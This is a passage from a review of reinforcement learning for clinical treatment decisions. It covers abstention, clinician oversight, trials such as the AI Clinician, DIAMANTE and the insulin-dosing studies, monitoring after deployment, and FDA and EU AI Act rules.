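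Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tried models that could abstain from recommending whether to give a massive blood transfusion after an accident. They trained the models on 32,480 records, and their preferred version left the decision to the doctor for 15% of new patients. The estimated results were close to the clinicians', so the benefit is still unproven.

Abstention makes oversight safer only if a system is uncertain in the cases where it is wrong. Suppose 20 of a system's 1,000 recommendations would be unsafe, and it abstains from 150. If the 150 include half of the unsafe ones, 10 remain, and doctors who stop 83% of unsafe recommendations let about 2 through. If abstention is unrelated to safety, about 17 remain and about 3 get through, almost the same as without abstention. In both cases, doctors must make the 150 decisions unaided.

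Confounding is the hardest case, because a system with thousands of records can produce a narrow range that is still wrong. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* proposes widening the range to allow for causes of treatment that are missing from the records. In the example above, this could turn a range of 2 to 6 into one of −1 to 9, and the system would abstain. This improves on a purely statistical range, but the designers have to choose how much to widen it, because they can't work that out from the records.

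### Staying close to what the records support

Designers can also prevent a system from recommending treatments that are rare in the records, as Tang and colleagues and the AI Clinician's designers did. But a series of common treatments can still lead a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover. For example, very few patients may have had their fluids reduced six times in a row, even if many had them reduced once.

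*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, 2025) presents a method that restricts both the treatments a policy recommends and the patient states it is expected to reach. On sepsis records from MIMIC-III, the method was significantly better than the alternatives at avoiding situations outside the data. This limits guesswork, but the policy can still recommend a treatment that is well documented but wrong.

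These limits remove many of the bizarre doses that doctors most easily recognise, so the remaining errors look more like ordinary care. Fewer unsafe recommendations would reach doctors, but doctors would probably catch a smaller share of them than the 83% caught in the simulation.

### Matching review to the risk

Zhao's argument that less reversible actions need more evidence also applies to oversight. Since clinicians cannot check everything thoroughly, they should supervise decisions about drugs and devices more closely than phone messages. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly suggests checking treatment decisions before they take effect and administrative tasks afterwards. These principles are sensible, but neither source cites a trial comparing this approach with reviewing everything the same way.

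Suppose doctors in the 12-patient unit fully reviewed only the 12 largest changes a day, and nurses watched the effects of the other 60. At 5.4 minutes each, the full reviews would take 65 minutes instead of six and a half hours. But small changes can add up to a dangerous one. Ten successive increases of 0.02 would take a norepinephrine dose from 0.10 to 0.30 in 40 hours without one large change. The rule would therefore need to limit the total change as well as each step.

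Sending staff too many warnings to review can cause alert fatigue, especially when few of them matter. If only 5 of 100 warnings matter, a nurse who dismisses them all unread is right 95 times. Raising the threshold for a warning helps by reducing their number, but it also lets more errors pass without one. Designers should therefore measure both the number of warnings and how often staff respond to the ones that matter.

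Relying on AI for a long time can also weaken clinicians' judgement and practical skills. According to *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, this loss of skill is especially pronounced in training settings. It would be a particular problem with systems that abstain, because they take over the routine decisions junior doctors learn from and leave them the difficult ones.

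*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI for sepsis care, recommends that clinicians assess the patient before looking at the system's advice, check the advice for contradictions and practise in simulations with deliberately wrong recommendations. Clinicians who assess the patient first keep using their own judgement and have an independent dose to compare with the system's, as in the Imperial experiment. This step also takes time, so a hospital that adopts a system to save doctors' time may be tempted to skip it.

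## From research prototype to use with patients

Clinicians can limit the harm a policy does by checking its recommendations, but only studies with patients can show whether it helps. Some RL systems have reached such studies much faster than others. Researchers have already run randomised trials of text messages selected by RL and of software that recommends insulin doses. The AI Clinician dates from 2018, but the latest registry copies still list its bedside study as not started.

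### Two ways to grade progress

Zhao grades healthcare RL on an "evidence ladder" with six rungs.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Reasons for the choice of states, actions and rewards, and review by the people affected |
| 2. Identification | Can old records support the comparison? | Checks for confounding, missing data, rare treatments and errors of timing |
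| 3. Estimation | Does the policy seem better than current care? | Several off-policy estimates, their uncertainty, and simple policies for comparison |
| 4. Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Tests on subgroups, under other assumptions and in worst cases |
| 5. Prospective study | Does the system help in real work? | Silent trials, micro-randomised trials, controlled introduction |
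| 6. Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, response to changes, repeated audits |

A system can reach a late stage of development without meeting the requirements of earlier stages. For example, a hospital could run a sepsis policy smoothly at the bedside and still get wrong doses from it because its developers had paired each dose with measurements taken after it was given.

The fifth rung is also very broad, since it includes both silent deployment, which doesn't change anyone's care, and large randomised trials. Zhao therefore wants each study to state the furthest stage it has reached: retrospective analysis, external validation, silent deployment, assisted use, randomised evaluation or monitored operation.

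*Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) uses nine readiness levels adapted from a NASA scale. At levels 1 and 2, researchers describe a problem and propose a solution, and at levels 3 and 4 they build a model. At level 5 they validate it in a setting that was not used to develop it. At level 6 the model runs in real time, but staff do not see its output. At level 7 researchers test whether the model fits into the unit's work, and at level 8 they test its clinical effect. Level 9 is routine use.

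Readiness levels measure how close a system is to routine use, while the ladder tracks what its developers have established about it. The sepsis policy with the timing error could therefore reach level 7 despite failing on the second rung.

### The AI Clinician after 2018

The AI Clinician went through the first three steps in the 2018 paper, although critics dispute how well it passed them. The test on a second database put it at readiness level 5. Its designers later used old records to count its hazardous recommendations, and some of the designers helped test made-up recommendations on doctors in a simulated ward. Neither study involved patients who were in hospital at the time.

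The next study was AI Clinician XP1 (NCT05287477). MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry for the follow-up study, describes XP1 as a safety test in "shadow mode". The team at Imperial College London showed batches of patient data, with names removed, to off-duty intensive care clinicians. The team aimed to develop software that could connect to live hospital records and to check the algorithm's safety on current British patients, since it had learned from American ones. The entry does not give XP1's results.

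XP1 tests the AI Clinician prospectively, but only at the most basic level. Off-duty clinicians can say whether a dose looks dangerous, but they cannot examine the patient. Because nobody acts on the advice, this kind of study cannot show how it affects patients' health.

The follow-up study, XP2 (NCT05748301), is designed to run the system in real time on dedicated bedside computers in four intensive care units at two London hospital trusts. The 64 planned participants include both doctors and patients. The patients must be adults whose sepsis began within the past 24 hours, who have no limits on their treatment, and whose doctors expect them to survive for more than a day. Patients with limits on treatment are easier to exclude at the bedside than in old records, because the doctors know which patients have those limits.

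Each time doctors evaluate a recommendation, the researchers will ask them three questions:

- Does the suggested dose seem appropriate, too high or too low?
- Will you change your prescription because of it?
- Would you intervene if a machine were about to give this dose automatically?

A doctor who answers yes to the second question changes a real patient's treatment. XP2 would therefore go beyond silent running, although the registry lists it as observational. The researchers also plan to record how many patients the system identifies each week, how often it fails or responds late, and what percentage of the data it needs is available around the clock. They will interview two participants at the end.

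XP2 has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients do better with the system. Its designers present it as preparation for a large randomised trial that would test this. MedPath's 2025 copy of the registry entry lists the study as not yet recruiting, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's 2026 copy, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists it as not yet enrolling. Registry entries can be out of date, but if these are right, XP2 has no participants yet and therefore no results.

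### Trials of messages and coaching

RL systems that send messages have got much further toward use with patients. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports on the DIAMANTE trial, which aimed to get people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to walk more. For 24 weeks, one group received daily text messages selected by an RL algorithm. Another group received messages picked at random from the same collection, and a control group received only a weekly question about their mood.

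The algorithm was a contextual bandit, a simple form of RL that learns which choice works best in which circumstances but does not plan ahead. Each morning it chose the type of message and the time of day most likely to increase that day's step count. It used Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible effects for each option, draws a random value from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. Options with little data have wide ranges, so the algorithm still tries them occasionally.

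The trial's statistical model gives these estimates of daily steps:

| Group | People | Day 1 | Gain by day 168 | Day 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages selected by RL | 55 | 3,197 | 606 | 3,803 |
| Random messages | 56 | 3,698 | 59 | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question | 57 | 3,480 | 136 | 3,616 |

The RL group's steps increased significantly faster than those of the other two groups, and Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the method works. But the RL group started lowest, and a group that starts low by chance tends to catch up without any help. By the end, it was fewer than 50 steps a day ahead of the group that received random messages. The unmodelled averages for the first day were further apart, at 2,277 steps in the RL group, 3,471 in the random group and 3,701 in the control group.

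The RL group also received more messages, about 1.85 a day compared with 1.56 in the random group, based on the published percentages. The algorithm learned to avoid "no message", which the random selection often produced. The extra messages may have helped, but a fixed rule could have sent them without any learning.

The sample and the statistical model weaken the result further. Aguilera and colleagues had planned for 276 participants, recruited 195 and analysed 168, leaving out people who did not install or keep the app or who had too little usable step data. Their statistical model let starting levels vary between people but used the same trend for everyone in a group. If people's trends differed, the reported confidence intervals are too narrow. DIAMANTE tested RL in a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence that choosing messages by RL works better than choosing them at random.

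Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, used a similar algorithm to help people with type 2 diabetes take their pills. In their trial, REINFORCE, 60 patients received electronic pill bottles that recorded when they took their medicine. The researchers randomised 29 to daily text messages and 31 to no messages except technical reminders about the bottles. The reward was the share of the previous day's doses the patient had taken. From this, the algorithm learned which features to put in the next message, such as a positive or negative tone, a mention of loved ones, or the number of days in the past week the patient had taken the pills.

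Over six months, patients took 74.3% of their doses with the messages and 67.7% without them, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting for differences between the groups raised this to 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). The result depends heavily on that adjustment, because adherence varied so much between patients (standard deviation about 30 points) that the unadjusted difference could easily be due to chance. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of personalisation from the benefit of getting messages at all, because no group received ordinary messages.

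HeartSteps used micro-randomised trials, which make a new random choice each time a prompt could be sent. A trial in which 40 people could each get five prompts a day for 30 days would include 6,000 randomised decisions, enough to detect quite small effects on what people do in the next hour. But with only 40 people, it would provide little evidence about whether they were healthier a year later.

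The best evidence of an effect on health comes from a trial by Piette and colleagues. They randomised 278 American veterans with chronic back pain either to standard cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone or to a version that used RL and automated calls to personalise treatment. According to Psychiatric News (2022), the standard group was offered 45-minute sessions with a therapist, and the RL version took less of the therapists' time with results that were no worse. According to Healio (2022), after six months twice as many patients in the RL group as in the standard group had a clinically meaningful improvement in pain intensity and pain-related disability.

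Patients notice these outcomes, unlike a step count. The trial mainly aimed to show that the RL version was not inferior, so the finding that it may be better needs confirmation. The trial also compared two whole programmes, so the automated calls may have contributed as much as the algorithm.

### Trials of drug doses

Insulin dosing is the clearest case of RL for drug treatment moving from old records to patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system developed from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. One part predicts how a patient's blood sugar will respond to insulin, and the other learns a dosing policy by trying doses on this simulated patient. The team also trained the policy to imitate clinicians, which keeps its doses within a reasonable range.

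They then tested the system in stages:

1. **Old cases from a hospital that supplied training data.** For 40 patients, an expert panel chose reference doses. The system's doses differed from them by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones.
2. **Old cases from another hospital.** For 45 patients, experts compared the system's plan with the treating doctor's and preferred the system's about 65% of the time.
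3. **Use at the bedside.** Endocrinologists assessed the system's plans for 20 patients. In a repeat review at least two weeks after the first, they adopted 77.5% of the plans.
4. **A small trial.** Sixteen patients received treatment guided by the system for five days, and doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre between the first and last day, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar.

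The small trial had no comparison group. The patients were in hospital to get their blood sugar under control, so their levels would probably have fallen under ordinary care too.

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) provided the missing comparison in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. Their system, iNCDSS, appears to be the same one or a later version, because they describe the same earlier stages of testing and several of them worked on both studies. They randomised 149 patients with type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals. For five days, either the system recommended insulin doses and doctors confirmed them, or senior endocrinologists set the doses.

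Patients' blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists, an adjusted difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). Ying and colleagues had decided beforehand to call the system non-inferior if the trial could rule out a loss of more than 6 points, or about 86 minutes a day in the target range. The interval rules out a loss of more than about 39 minutes a day, so the system met that standard. The interval also includes zero, so the trial does not show that the system was better.

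Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations (98.9%), so patients received almost exactly the treatment it recommended, which makes the result easier to interpret than most. But the trial's design called for doses based on the recommendations, so the figure does not show how often doctors would follow them by choice. Doctors rejected only eight recommendations, so the trial also provides very little evidence about whether they would catch a dangerous dose.

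Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) reviewed this trial and six others in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. They praise this trial's choice of experienced endocrinologists as the comparison, but point out that the trial was short and took place only in specialist wards. None of the seven trials found an increase in severe low blood sugar, but most were small, and one had only six participants. The systems used a variety of methods, so the review is not evidence about RL in particular.

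One of the oldest systems, tested in the 2014 propofol study by Moore, Pyeatt and Doufas, also had the most authority to act. The software set the volunteers' doses itself, in a closed loop. A study in volunteers can show that automatic control is feasible, but not that surgical patients would do better with it.

In intensive care, the nearest equivalent to the insulin work is a system for controlling blood sugar after heart surgery. Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja report in *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care* that, in several rounds of human evaluation, its recommendations were at least as safe, accurate and acceptable as those of experienced clinicians. They still regard existing RL studies in critical care as a source of hypotheses and call for prospective evaluation before clinical use.

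Zhao's definitions give the following places on the ladder:

| System | Highest rung | Furthest study | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch ventilator policies with six reward weightings | Stress testing | Old records | Estimated value only |
| AI Clinician | Prospective study | Shadow mode | Safety, without affecting care |
| Propofol control | Prospective study | Closed loop in volunteers | Control of the drug |
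| HeartSteps | Prospective study | Micro-randomised trials | Behaviour: physical activity |
| DIAMANTE | Prospective study | Randomised trial | Behaviour: steps |
| REINFORCE | Prospective study | Randomised trial | Behaviour: pills taken |
| Pain therapy | Prospective study | Randomised trial | Health: pain and disability |
| Insulin dosing | Prospective study | Randomised trial | Health marker: blood sugar |

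Seven of the eight are at the same level, even though the AI Clinician has not yet guided anyone's treatment and the insulin system has matched specialists in a randomised trial. Zhao's more detailed labels are therefore more informative than the level alone. The insulin trial lasted five days and the two text-message trials about six months, which is too short to show that a benefit lasts.

Getting patients to take more pills or walk more does not guarantee better health. The pills help only if they are the right ones, and a few hundred extra steps a day may not noticeably change blood sugar. Lauffenburger and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which RL messages led to more exercise and lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months. That trial had only 27 patients, so larger trials are needed to measure whether health improves.

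### Why so few systems have reached patients

The gap between research and use is widest in intensive care. Berkhout and colleagues graded 1,263 studies of intensive-care AI published between July 2020 and June 2024.

| Studies | Total | Level 4 or below | Level 5 | Levels 6 to 8 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 1,263 | 936 (74%) | 302 (24%) | 25 (2%) | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40 | 33 (83%) | 7 (17%) | 0 | 0 |
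| Treatment recommendations, by any method | 49 | 36 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis of images and video | 62 | 37 | 12 | 13 | 0 |

None of the 40 RL studies got past level 5, but this does not show that RL is doing worse than other methods. If each had the same 2% chance as the other studies, the chance that none would get further would be about 45%. The figures therefore don't require an explanation specific to RL, such as the difficulty of explaining its policies. None of the 403 studies aimed at predicting death got past level 5 either. Image analysis has done best, perhaps because a clinician can check the result by looking at the image.

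The review leaves out registered but unpublished trials, so it could not have counted XP2. It also cannot show what has happened in intensive care since June 2024.

Weak evidence is a good explanation for why sepsis systems have not reached patients. Hospitals have little reason to try a policy whose estimated benefit may come from confounding or a timing error. The developers of the insulin system were in a better position because experts could judge its doses before any patient received them. But better evidence from records has not been enough to bring systems into clinical use. Berkhout and colleagues found that the share of studies with external validation rose from 14% in 2020 to 34% in 2024, while the share that went beyond external validation rose only from 1% to 3%.

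The insulin trials don't fit well with the idea that doctors distrust these systems. The insulin system uses deep learning, which is harder to inspect than the AI Clinician's table of 750 rows, yet doctors adopted most of its recommendations. Distrust may still matter elsewhere, because these doctors had agreed to take part in a trial, and some worked at the hospital that developed the system.

Research on decision support in general also suggests that trust is one obstacle among several. Böhm-Hustede, Lubasch and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers and facilitators to the implementation and adoption*, combined 30 reviews covering 721 studies and found 101 factors that affect whether clinicians use such systems. Trust and fit with the workflow each appeared in 20 of the reviews, usability and usefulness each in 22, and training and the organisation's readiness in 21. These counts don't measure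 how much each factor matters.

**Poor fit with workflow and record systems** is a practical problem. The AI Clinician learned from 48 variables, but Sabounchi and colleagues describe intensive care records with missing values, late entries, inconsistent units and drug doses without precise times. Many hospitals also lack the basic systems. On a common scale of digital maturity, advanced decision support comes at stage 6 of 7. Böhm-Hustede and colleagues cite assessments in which only 13 of 130 English hospital trusts and 15.8% of 1,026 American hospitals had reached stage 6 or 7. None of 1,584 German hospitals had passed stage 5.

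The insulin trial avoided much of this difficulty because the glucose meters sent their readings to the hospital's computer system automatically and the software only had to update doses once a day. Some hospitals have advanced systems, so poor infrastructure cannot explain why no trial has taken place there.

**Cost** depends heavily on what a trial has to measure. To compare death rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs roughly

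$$n=\frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. Suppose a sepsis policy would lower deaths from 22.5%, the rate in the AI Clinician's training data, to 20%. A trial would need about 4,200 patients in each group, or 8,400 altogether. If doctors followed only part of the advice and the benefit was half as large, it would need more than 34,000. Ying and colleagues calculated that they needed 142 patients, because they measured blood sugar continuously instead of counting deaths.

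A hospital also needs a reason to pay. The pain programme saved therapists' time, but a sepsis system that gives doctors extra recommendations to review may take up more of theirs. Berkhout and colleagues list weak business cases, lack of funding and burdensome legislation among the barriers, and note that most of the money goes to developing new models instead of putting existing ones into use. They did not measure how much each barrier contributes. Regulation probably matters more for drug doses than for messages about walking, but the trials did not test this.

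Sepsis policies learn from old records because experimenting on very ill patients raises ethical problems, but these problems do not rule out a trial of a finished policy. Peake and colleagues could randomise patients with septic shock to two approaches to fluids and vasopressors because nobody knew which was better. A trial of an RL policy could be justified in the same way if its recommendations stayed within the range that doctors already consider reasonable. Extreme recommendations would be much harder to justify.

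For sepsis, the main obstacles seem to be weak evidence and the cost of a large trial. Funders are unlikely to pay for a trial with thousands of patients based on disputed estimates, and the estimates will remain disputed without one. Better explanations would not solve either problem, but better record systems would make a trial cheaper.

### What trials of messages say about drug doses

Reinforcement learning systems that send messages to patients reached trials sooner mainly because a bad message does little harm, so researchers can start with random messages and let the algorithm improve over time. Researchers also learn the result of each message within a day, no clinician has to approve it, and the system needs only a phone and a sensor.

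The same freedom to experiment makes these trials a poor guide to sepsis treatment. In DIAMANTE, chance and the algorithm decided who got which message, so hidden differences between patients could not have influenced the choice. In the sepsis records, doctors chose the doses for reasons that were only partly recorded. A successful messaging trial, in which the algorithm learns from its own experiments, therefore does not test whether an algorithm can learn a safe dose from doctors' past decisions.

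For drug dosing, the methods of these trials are more useful than their results. DIAMANTE included a group that received random messages, which gave it a chance to separate the effect of RL from the effect of messages in general, but REINFORCE had no such group. If a sepsis trial compares an RL policy only with usual care, a benefit could come from reminding doctors to review the dose every four hours. A third group, in which the computer prompts a review without recommending a dose, would show whether the policy itself helps.

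The insulin trials are more relevant, because the policy was learned from old records and recommended real doses. But a doctor can see the effect of insulin within hours, compare it with an agreed target and correct the next dose. In sepsis, experts disagree about the right dose of fluids and vasopressors, and the most important outcome may come weeks later. Success with insulin therefore supports using RL for other decisions with quick, measurable results, such as controlling blood sugar in intensive care, more than it supports using RL for sepsis treatment.

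## Approval, monitoring and responsibility after launch

A doctor who rejects a dangerous dose for one patient cannot tell from the bedside whether the system has started recommending such doses on other wards, or whether patients with kidney failure are doing worse under it. Somebody has to compare results across patients, approve changes to the software and take responsibility for any harm. No RL system for sepsis appears to have reached routine use, so this oversight exists mostly as rules and proposals.

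The surveys give little space to approval, monitoring and responsibility after launch. Zhao discusses monitoring, overrides and rollback (a return to an earlier version) but not the law. Perera and colleagues list medico-legal accountability among the main challenges.

### How deployment changes the data

Records from before launch show what doctors chose on their own, while later records show what they chose after seeing the system's advice. The next version of the system may learn from those later records.

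If doctors nearly always follow the advice, the records soon contain too few other treatments to compare it with. In the Chinese insulin trial, doctors rejected only eight of 760 recommendations, so a new version trained on those patients would learn almost nothing about the alternatives. Zhao points out that doctors may also learn to anticipate the system. A doctor who expects it to recommend a vasopressor at noon may start the drug at 11:30. The records then show agreement at noon, even though the doctor had already changed the treatment in anticipation of the advice.

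Doctors' overrides can introduce errors into a new version of the system even when the doctors are right. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, but 200 of them have weak hearts. Doctors can see this on an ultrasound scan, but the system's data do not include the scan.

| Patients | Survival with fluid | Survival with a vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| 800 with normal hearts | 90% | 80% |
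| 200 with weak hearts | 40% | 60% |
| All 1,000 | 80% | 76% |

The system cannot tell the two groups apart, so it recommends fluid for everyone, which is the better choice on average. Doctors follow the advice for the 800 and give the other 200 a vasopressor. 840 patients survive, 40 more than if everyone had received fluid.

In the new records, 90% of the patients who got fluid survived, compared with 60% of those who got a vasopressor. Fluid's advantage seems to have grown from 4 percentage points to 30, because doctors withheld it from the patients it would have harmed. A system retrained on these records will recommend fluid more strongly. If its screen shows the estimated values, a doctor who wants to override it will see a predicted loss of 30 points in survival. If doctors stop overriding the system as a result, the extra 40 patients will die.

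Removing the overridden cases from the training data would not help, because survival with fluid would still be 90% among the remaining 800 patients. Adding the scan results would solve the problem, and asking doctors why they overrode the advice could show the designers that the scans were missing. Zhao wants studies to specify how they analyse overrides and whether recommendations affect documentation or future training data.

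A fixed policy avoids this loop because it never learns from the new records, but it can go out of date as patients, staffing and standards of care change. The AI Clinician's training data, for example, end in 2012.

### What a hospital would monitor

Zhao recommends monitoring the system's actions, uncertainty, overrides, outcomes (overall and by patient group) and data quality. The examples below are invented, and each change in them has more than one possible cause.

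| What to monitor | Example of a change | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended actions | High vasopressor doses rise from 5% to 12% of recommendations | Sicker patients, or a faulty update |
| Uncertainty | More patients are unlike any in the training data | A new patient population, or wrongly recorded units |
| Overrides | Doctors reject 10% of recommendations instead of 30% | Better advice, or less careful checking |
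| Outcomes by group | More deaths among patients on dialysis | Harm that the overall average hides, or chance |
| Data quality | Lactate results are missing for a third of patients | A broken link to the laboratory, or fewer tests |

Response times can help explain a fall in overrides. If doctors now accept most recommendations within two seconds, they are probably not checking them.

Death rates are the most important measure, but changes in them take a long time to detect. In a unit that treats 300 patients with sepsis a year and has a true death rate of 22.5%, chance alone could move the annual figure by nearly 5 percentage points either way. For a group of 50 patients, it could move the figure by almost 12 points. A single hospital could therefore miss a serious rise in deaths for years, and would need to pool its results with other hospitals that use the same version of the system.

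Hospitals can detect problems faster by monitoring for dangerous recommendations. Festor and colleagues defined four hazards for the AI Clinician, with exact limits for each. One is giving no vasopressor and at most 20 millilitres of fluid an hour when mean arterial pressure is below 55 mmHg. Another is giving more than 0.65 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute when the pressure is above 95 mmHg. A hospital could automatically block such recommendations and send them to a senior doctor.

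In the old records, about 2% of the original system's recommendations were hazardous by these definitions. In a 12-patient unit with 72 recommendations a day, that rate would produce about ten hazardous recommendations a week. Staff could review that many, but could not sensibly shut the system down for each one. A sudden rise to 30 a week would be a better reason to suspend it.

Zhao says that material drift should trigger review, rollback or a new prospective evaluation, but does not define "material". The hospital should set limits for drift before launch, because a bad month is easy to explain away afterwards. It might review the system within days if data are missing, but if a dangerous dose reaches a patient, it should stop the system until someone has found the cause.

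Records influenced by a faulty version remain after the hospital restores an earlier one. The hospital therefore needs to store the version number with every recommendation so that developers can identify those records before they retrain the system. A system that learns continuously also needs regular saved copies so that there is an earlier version to restore.

Zhao wants each study to state who is responsible for approval and who may intervene, but does not say who they should be. The senior doctor on duty should be able to switch off an advisory system at any hour without asking a committee, because usual care is still available. Restarting the system is less urgent, so that decision could go to a hospital committee that includes clinicians, data specialists and someone independent of the developer. The developer will usually have to repair the fault, but should not be the only judge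 of whether the repair worked.

### Zhao's evidence card

Zhao proposes that every healthcare RL study publish an "evidence card", a structured record of what the researchers have established, under which assumptions, and what remains unknown. The table briefly fills in the card's seven items for the AI Clinician and adds questions a hospital could ask.

| Item | The AI Clinician | Questions for the developer |
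|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Advises intensive care doctors on sepsis every four hours, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor | Do the records show doses ordered or doses given? |
| Objective and constraints | +100 for survival to 90 days, −100 for death; rare treatments excluded | Who chose this goal, and what may the system never recommend? |
| Data provenance and identification | 17,083 admissions in Boston; in 237 of 750 states, at most 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment | What did the doctors know that the records omit? |
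| Policy learning and comparison | Policy iteration; compared with doctors' care and a zero-drug policy | Does it do better than a simple rule based on guidelines? |
| Evaluation and uncertainty | Weighted importance sampling; tested on a second database | What do other estimators show, and what is the effective sample size? |
| Robustness, fairness and failure analysis | Conflicting results on fluid in the two databases; about 2% of recommendations hazardous | How do results differ by patient group, and how did the 499 rejected models differ? |
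| Prospective status and governance | Shadow-mode study; bedside study registered but not listed as started | Who approves, suspends and updates it? |

The card would make gaps easier to find, and the last item would make it harder to present a result from old records as a clinical success. But the card is still a proposal, and Zhao does not report that anyone has completed one or that it helps hospitals make better decisions. It is also not a regulatory certification, as Zhao says, and a developer could fill in every item honestly for a policy that harms patients.

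### When the FDA treats advice as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance, explains which decision support falls outside the legal definition of a device. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria it interprets are in the statute. To be exempt, software must meet all of them:

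1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a stream of readings from a monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional. The FDA interprets this to exclude software that gives a specific treatment directive.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

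The FDA would almost certainly consider a sepsis dosing system like the AI Clinician a device. The system uses repeated measurements of heart rate and blood pressure, and the FDA classes software as a device if it analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to detect deterioration. The system also recommends one specific pair of doses. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that recommends a single option if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, but doctors disagree about doses in sepsis.

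The fourth criterion is also an obstacle. According to the FDA, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet it, because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA also warns that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

By contrast, the FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids, if it also meets the fourth criterion. Offering doctors a set of acceptable doses would therefore bring a sepsis system closer to meeting the third criterion, but would not change its inputs or the urgency of the decision. Neither this change nor better explanations would be enough to exempt the system.

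For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, summarise the data and clinical studies, and show when a patient's data are missing. In one FDA example, software recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Although it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, it still counts as a device because doctors cannot tell which inputs it used, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables influenced the advice.

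Software that makes recommendations to patients instead of professionals also meets the definition of a device. The FDA's separate policy for low-risk wellness products might cover prompts to walk more, but the agency lists software that calculates a patient's mealtime insulin dose as a device.

These criteria depend on the software's inputs, recommendations and purpose, so a fixed sepsis policy and one that keeps learning would be classified the same way. The developer of software classified as a device generally needs the FDA's authorisation before marketing it. An exemption does not show that the software's advice is good.

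### How the FDA approves planned updates

A significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new application. Developers can avoid repeated applications by asking the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. Such a plan is optional, as officials explained in the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

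Under the version the FDA issued in December 2024, a developer should state what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or drift in the data. It should keep test data separate from training data and set the standard for success beforehand. If an update fails for reasons the developer cannot resolve, it must record the failure and not release the update.

The developer should also compare each update with both the original device and the version it replaces, which can catch a slow decline. If each of ten updates lowers performance by 1 percentage point, each may look acceptable next to the version before it, but the tenth will be 10 points worse than the original.

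A dosing policy needs no such plan while it stays fixed. A plan could cover a developer retraining the policy every year and checking the result by hand. The guidance also covers systems that update automatically, and the FDA suggests setting clear boundaries for those updates. For a sepsis policy, one boundary might be that no recommended dose may move more than one level from the authorised version. But Healthcare Dive reported that, as of late 2024, the FDA had not authorised any device that adapts in this way.

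Testing the update is the harder problem. Developers of image software can compare a new version with expert readings of the images. For sepsis doses, nobody knows the right answer, so a developer would probably have to rely on off-policy estimates. The retrained system in the example with the weak hearts would easily pass such a test, because the test records would contain the same overrides and would also suggest that 90% of patients survive with fluid. A learning system for insulin is a more realistic candidate, because its results appear within hours.

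### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

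These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and the law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment came into force. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the new dates in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage and the dispatch of ambulances.
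- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, which include medical devices.

The second date applies to sepsis dosing software. The Act treats a medical device as high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most software that guides treatment. Those device rules already apply. Digital Policy Alert reports that the amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component" from August 2028. This should have little effect on dosing software that is itself the medical device.

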